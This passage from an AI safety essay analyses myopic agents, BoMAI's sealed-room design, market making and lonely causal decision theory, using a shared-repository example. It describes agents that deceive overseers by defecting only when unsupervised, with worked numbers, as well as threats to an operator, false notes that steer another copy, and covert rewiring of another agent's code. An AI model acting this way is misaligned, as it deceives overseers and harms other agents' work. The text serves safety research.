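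In the earlier example, A can pass its tests by renaming a function that B relies on. If this earns A even 0.1 more return than a harmless method, own-return credit trains A to do it every time, however much B loses, because those losses don't affect A's return.

Krueger and colleagues note in a footnote about recommender systems that a system with no incentive to change people's preferences doesn't thereby have an incentive to preserve them. They think having no incentive is often better, since a system with an incentive to preserve preferences might stop people from changing their minds because of good arguments. Similarly, path-specific objectives train an agent as if its action didn't affect something delicate, but they don't guarantee that it will stay unchanged. In a shared repository, the developers may want that guarantee for B's code, and they would need another method to get it,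 such as a penalty for breaking the code.

The argument is sound under the causal definition but nearly empty, because an agent's causal episode may include most of the world. To make it useful, developers have to shrink what the agent can affect. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) describe the most thorough attempt in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door opens, and the agent gets 0 for any remaining steps. The door locks again when an operator starts the next episode.

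Their reasoning is that BoMAI chooses actions only to maximise reward in its current episode, and it can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, which ends the episode. By then it has received all its rewards for that episode, so no change to the outside world can increase them.

This argument is about incentives and relies on both the credited episode and the causal episode. The agent tries to maximize the credited rewards, and the walls ensure that its actions cannot affect those rewards through the outside world. The causal episode is still large, because the operator leaves with whatever the agent told him, as intended. Cohen and colleagues hope that such an agent could propose groundbreaking research on cancer, for example. BoMAI's answers can therefore change the outside world a great deal, for good or ill, and Cohen and colleagues claim only that the agent will be unambitious.

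Cohen and colleagues accept that BoMAI may deceive the operator, because it has a reason to give convincing answers whether or not they are correct. They don't think this is dangerous, because people can discover a faulty answer, learn from it and ask for the best argument against the next proposal. That is less reassuring if the operator puts a faulty program into a repository and hundreds of other copies build on it before anyone notices.

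Cohen and colleagues take more seriously the concern that the agent could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. The agent can cause that damage only if the operator acts on its behalf, knowingly or not, after he leaves. Cohen and colleagues reply that an operator who receives a threat can choose to do nothing afterwards, so the threat is hardly credible. This reply works only if the operator knows he is acting for the agent, since an operator who carries out a harmful plan without realising it has no reason to stop.

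Even the incentive argument needs more than walls, because the agent acts on its beliefs. BoMAI learns a model of the world, and two models might fit all its past experience equally well: one in which its reward is the number the operator gives, and one in which its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, which somebody might change later. An agent that believed the second model might try to trick the operator into having the stored number changed after he leaves the room. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a causal diagram with good properties doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

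The remedy is to give the second kind of model a lower starting weight. Each model can use only ℓ cells of memory during an episode but has unlimited memory between episodes. Its starting weight, before any evidence, is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. A model that tracks only the room can wait until the door opens to work out what happens elsewhere. A model in which the current reward depends on outside events must track those events during the episode, which should take more memory. If it needs ten more cells and β is one half, its starting weight is 1,024 times smaller, other things being equal.

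They prove that, as β approaches zero, the probability that BoMAI eventually settles permanently on harmless models approaches 1. The proof assumes that the dangerous models need more memory. Their evidence for this is modest. Among programs that scored above the median on a public leaderboard of learning tasks, those built for larger environments used more memory. The result covers only the long run, and the algorithm needs far too much computation for anyone to build it.

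All of this depends on the isolation between agents working in practice. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents in a July evaluation had communicated with one another although they were supposed to be isolated. A developer who infers the boundary of the causal episode from the design of the test environment is making an assumption, and must inspect the actual channels between agents to confirm it.

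### The agent will not act through other agents

Debate among AI safety researchers has also produced a more specific hope, which is that a myopic system won't manipulate people or other systems to get its reward. The argument would go like this:

- The agent chooses actions for their effects on the rewards in its episode.
- None of those effects passes through another agent's choice.
- The agent therefore has no reason to influence other agents.

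This argument needs a limit on the routes by which actions affect rewards. The credited episode determines which rewards count, but not how an action can affect them. With a bonus of 2 and own-return credit, A is credited only with its own rewards, but one of them depends on B's choice. The causal episode doesn't help, because it includes everything that A brings about through B.

One way to limit the routes is to make the episode so short that no other agent has time to respond. *AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes a scheme with two models. One predicts what a human will finally believe about a question. The other, an adversary, produces arguments that move the human's belief as far as possible from the prediction. They take turns until the prediction stops changing, and the developers then deploy the predictor and discard the adversary. Each model should care only about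 its score for the current step. An adversary that cared about later steps might release its information in tiny pieces to collect more total reward.

Hubinger compares this with debate, which needs at least per-episode myopia. A debater that cares about its reward across all debates might behave well in some to get deployed, and then defect. But he thinks per-episode myopia is very hard to check, because an overseer who finds a model planning several steps ahead must also work out whether the plan extends past the end of the episode. To check for per-step myopia, the overseer only has to find out whether the model plans several steps ahead at all.

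Copies make the per-episode check even harder. In the repository game, B's reward arrives before A's bonus, so an overseer who looks only for plans that extend past A's last reward would approve copy A even if it were planning for B's benefit. The overseer has to check whose rewards the plan is meant to increase as well as when they arrive.

Per-step myopia does remove A's reason to steer B in that game. If A gets credit only for the current step, leaving the file earns 0 with or without a false note. Training no longer rewards the note but doesn't discourage it either, so a habit of writing such notes could survive.

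A single step can also include another agent's response if that agent's choice helps determine the step's score. Hubinger's adversary is designed to earn its score by changing a human's mind within one step. His predictor's output may influence the belief it is predicting, so it could score well by making its predictions come true. Hubinger mentions this possibility in a footnote and wants a predictor that ignores it. MONA's agent learned to signal to a frozen model once that model's decision set the score.

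### A theory that cuts the links to other agents

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021) proposes putting the limit in the agent's reasoning instead of in its rewards. An agent using lonely causal decision theory (LCDT) starts with an ordinary causal diagram. Before it decides, it finds every path from its current decision to any other agent's decision or to its own future decisions, and cuts the last link in each path. It then treats those decisions as beyond its influence.

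The agent still needs some expectation of what the others will do. It gets one by averaging their behaviour over its own prior, meaning the probabilities it gave to its possible actions before it decided. In the repository game, the link to cut is the one from the file to B's choice. Let q be A's prior probability of tidying, and let B use a tidy file with probability 0.9 and an untidy one with probability 0.1. While it decides, A takes B's chance of using the file to be

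$$u = 0.9\,q + 0.1\,(1-q)$$

whatever A does. With q at one half, u is also one half. Here are the values A gives to its options when the bonus is 2, first with ordinary causal reasoning and then with LCDT. A values either its own rewards or both copies' rewards.

| A's option | Own rewards, causal | Own rewards, LCDT | Both copies' rewards, causal | Both copies' rewards, LCDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
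| tidy the file | 0.8 | 0 | 3.6 | 2 |
| leave it | 0.2 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| leave it with a false note | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

An ordinary causal reasoner that wants only its own reward writes the false note. Under LCDT the note has no value, because A believes B will behave the same way with or without it. A also loses its reason to tidy, because it no longer expects a bonus for steering B honestly either.

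The two right-hand columns show that when A cares about both copies' rewards, LCDT leads it to tidy even though it thinks it can't affect B's choice. The file affects B's reward directly, and LCDT doesn't cut that link, because a reward isn't a decision. A expects B to use the file half the time and wants the file to be in good order when B does.

The result depends on the prior. Tidying costs 1 and gains B 3 whenever B uses the file, so its advantage is 3u − 1, which is positive if q is above about 0.29. A therefore tidies only if it expects itself to. "LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory" says that the prior matters only when the agent can influence something through a path that contains no other agents, and another agent also influences that thing. B's reward meets both conditions. The paper doesn't settle how an agent should compute its prior, which made no difference in the problems it tests.

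### Why its inventors wanted such a limited agent

Their main concern was deception, as in this problem. An agent passes through a series of points it can't tell apart. At the early points, an overseer is watching, so defecting earns 1 and ends the run. At the later, unsupervised points, defecting earns 4. Cooperating moves the agent on to the next point, except at the last one, where it earns nothing.

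Suppose there is one point of each kind and the agent defects with probability d at each. Its expected reward is d + 4d(1 − d), which is highest when d is 5/8. If a hundred unsupervised points follow the supervised one, the best d is only about 0.05, so the agent gets past the overseer 95 times in 100 and then almost always defects at least once. An LCDT agent always defects. It believes its action has no effect on the overseer, so it sees nothing to gain by cooperating at a supervised point, and it knows defecting earns more reward at an unsupervised one. This is the intended result, because the agent then misbehaves in training, where people can see and correct it.

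They also considered weaker versions that cut a link only after the path has passed through a set number of agents. In another of their test problems, allowing influence over even one agent brought deception back.

An LCDT agent believes it can't influence people, so it won't ask somebody to open a door. If a human gives its rewards directly, it sees no reason to prefer one action over another. The researchers accept these limitations and propose a narrower use, in which the agent's only aim is to match what some wise and careful process would do next. Their example is HCH, an imagined arrangement in which a human answers a question with the help of simulated humans, each of whom has the same kind of help. Matching a prediction doesn't require influencing anyone, so LCDT removes nothing the agent needs.

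One commenter doubted that this would work. To imitate HCH accurately, an LCDT agent may need parts of its own computation to be agents. It would then assume that it can't influence those parts and make poor decisions about how to run the simulation. One of the researchers agreed that this was a concern. He hoped that the agent could simulate other agents without such parts, but admitted that doing this efficiently might be impossible.

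### Strange beliefs and unmarked agents

Another objection is that LCDT can require an agent to hold false beliefs about the effects of its actions. An LCDT agent that burns a person's kite must still expect the person to fly it as often as before, because the agent can't believe that its action changed what the person does. Similarly, suppose A can earn 0.1 for freeing up storage by deleting the repository's shared file. B can't use a missing file, so A would get no bonus. But under LCDT, A still expects B to use the file half the time, so A values deleting the file at 1.1 and leaving it alone at 1.

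The commenter who raised the kite example thought that an LCDT agent would accept almost any harm to other agents for a tiny gain elsewhere. One of the researchers replied that the contradiction arises only when the agent makes a decision, since it learns about the world with its ordinary causal model. He granted that such an agent might do harmful things, and said that LCDT is meant to ensure it does them in training too. The commenter accepted that LCDT might prevent deception, but asked how developers would find a version that behaved well when, in almost every task, it gives no weight to harming agents. That question seems to me the more serious one for shared repositories, because nearly everything a copy does there affects somebody else's work.

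The cut links also don't stop an agent from changing the effects of another agent's choice. One commenter imagined an agent that swaps the wires of two buttons, so that each does what the other used to do. This changes what a person's press does without influencing which button they press. A copy could do the same to B by rewriting a function that B is about to call. The researchers answered that an LCDT agent has no reason to hide such interference, because it doesn't think hiding it would change what anyone does. The commenter agreed, but pointed out that the agent has no reason to reveal the interference either. If developers keep correcting the cases they notice, the unnoticed ones will remain.

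LCDT also needs a criterion for what counts as an agent. If A's causal model represents B as an ordinary program that reads a file and produces output, the path contains no agent's decision to cut, so the false note is worth 2 again. The researchers acknowledge that all their guarantees disappear in this case. They suggest teaching the system to see agents where humans do, because people tend to see too many, which would err on the safe side. In a repository, the system would have to distinguish other copies from test scripts and build tools, and some tools now contain a language model.

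Someone could exploit the same gap with copies. One commenter described an outside party that simulates 1,000 copies of an LCDT agent and rewards them for taking an action the party wants. The program that gives the rewards can be too simple to count as an agent, so LCDT doesn't cut the causal link from the agent's decision to that program. An agent that can't tell whether it is one of the simulated copies may then take the action in the real world too. The commenter suggested better priors or a different decision theory as possible answers.

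Finally, ordinary training would work against LCDT. LCDT is a decision rule, and the values in its diagrams are the agent's own, which needn't match the rewards that train it. Suppose developers train an LCDT copy A with own-return credit and a bonus of 2. A is indifferent between leaving the file alone and adding a false note, so it sometimes adds one. The note earns 2 and leaving the file alone earns 0.2 on average, so the updates reinforce the note even though A never wrote it to fool B. The researchers hope that an overseer could one day check both whether a model decides as LCDT does and whether it has marked the right things as agents. A model that is myopic in some other way would fail that check, but they had no usable version of the check.
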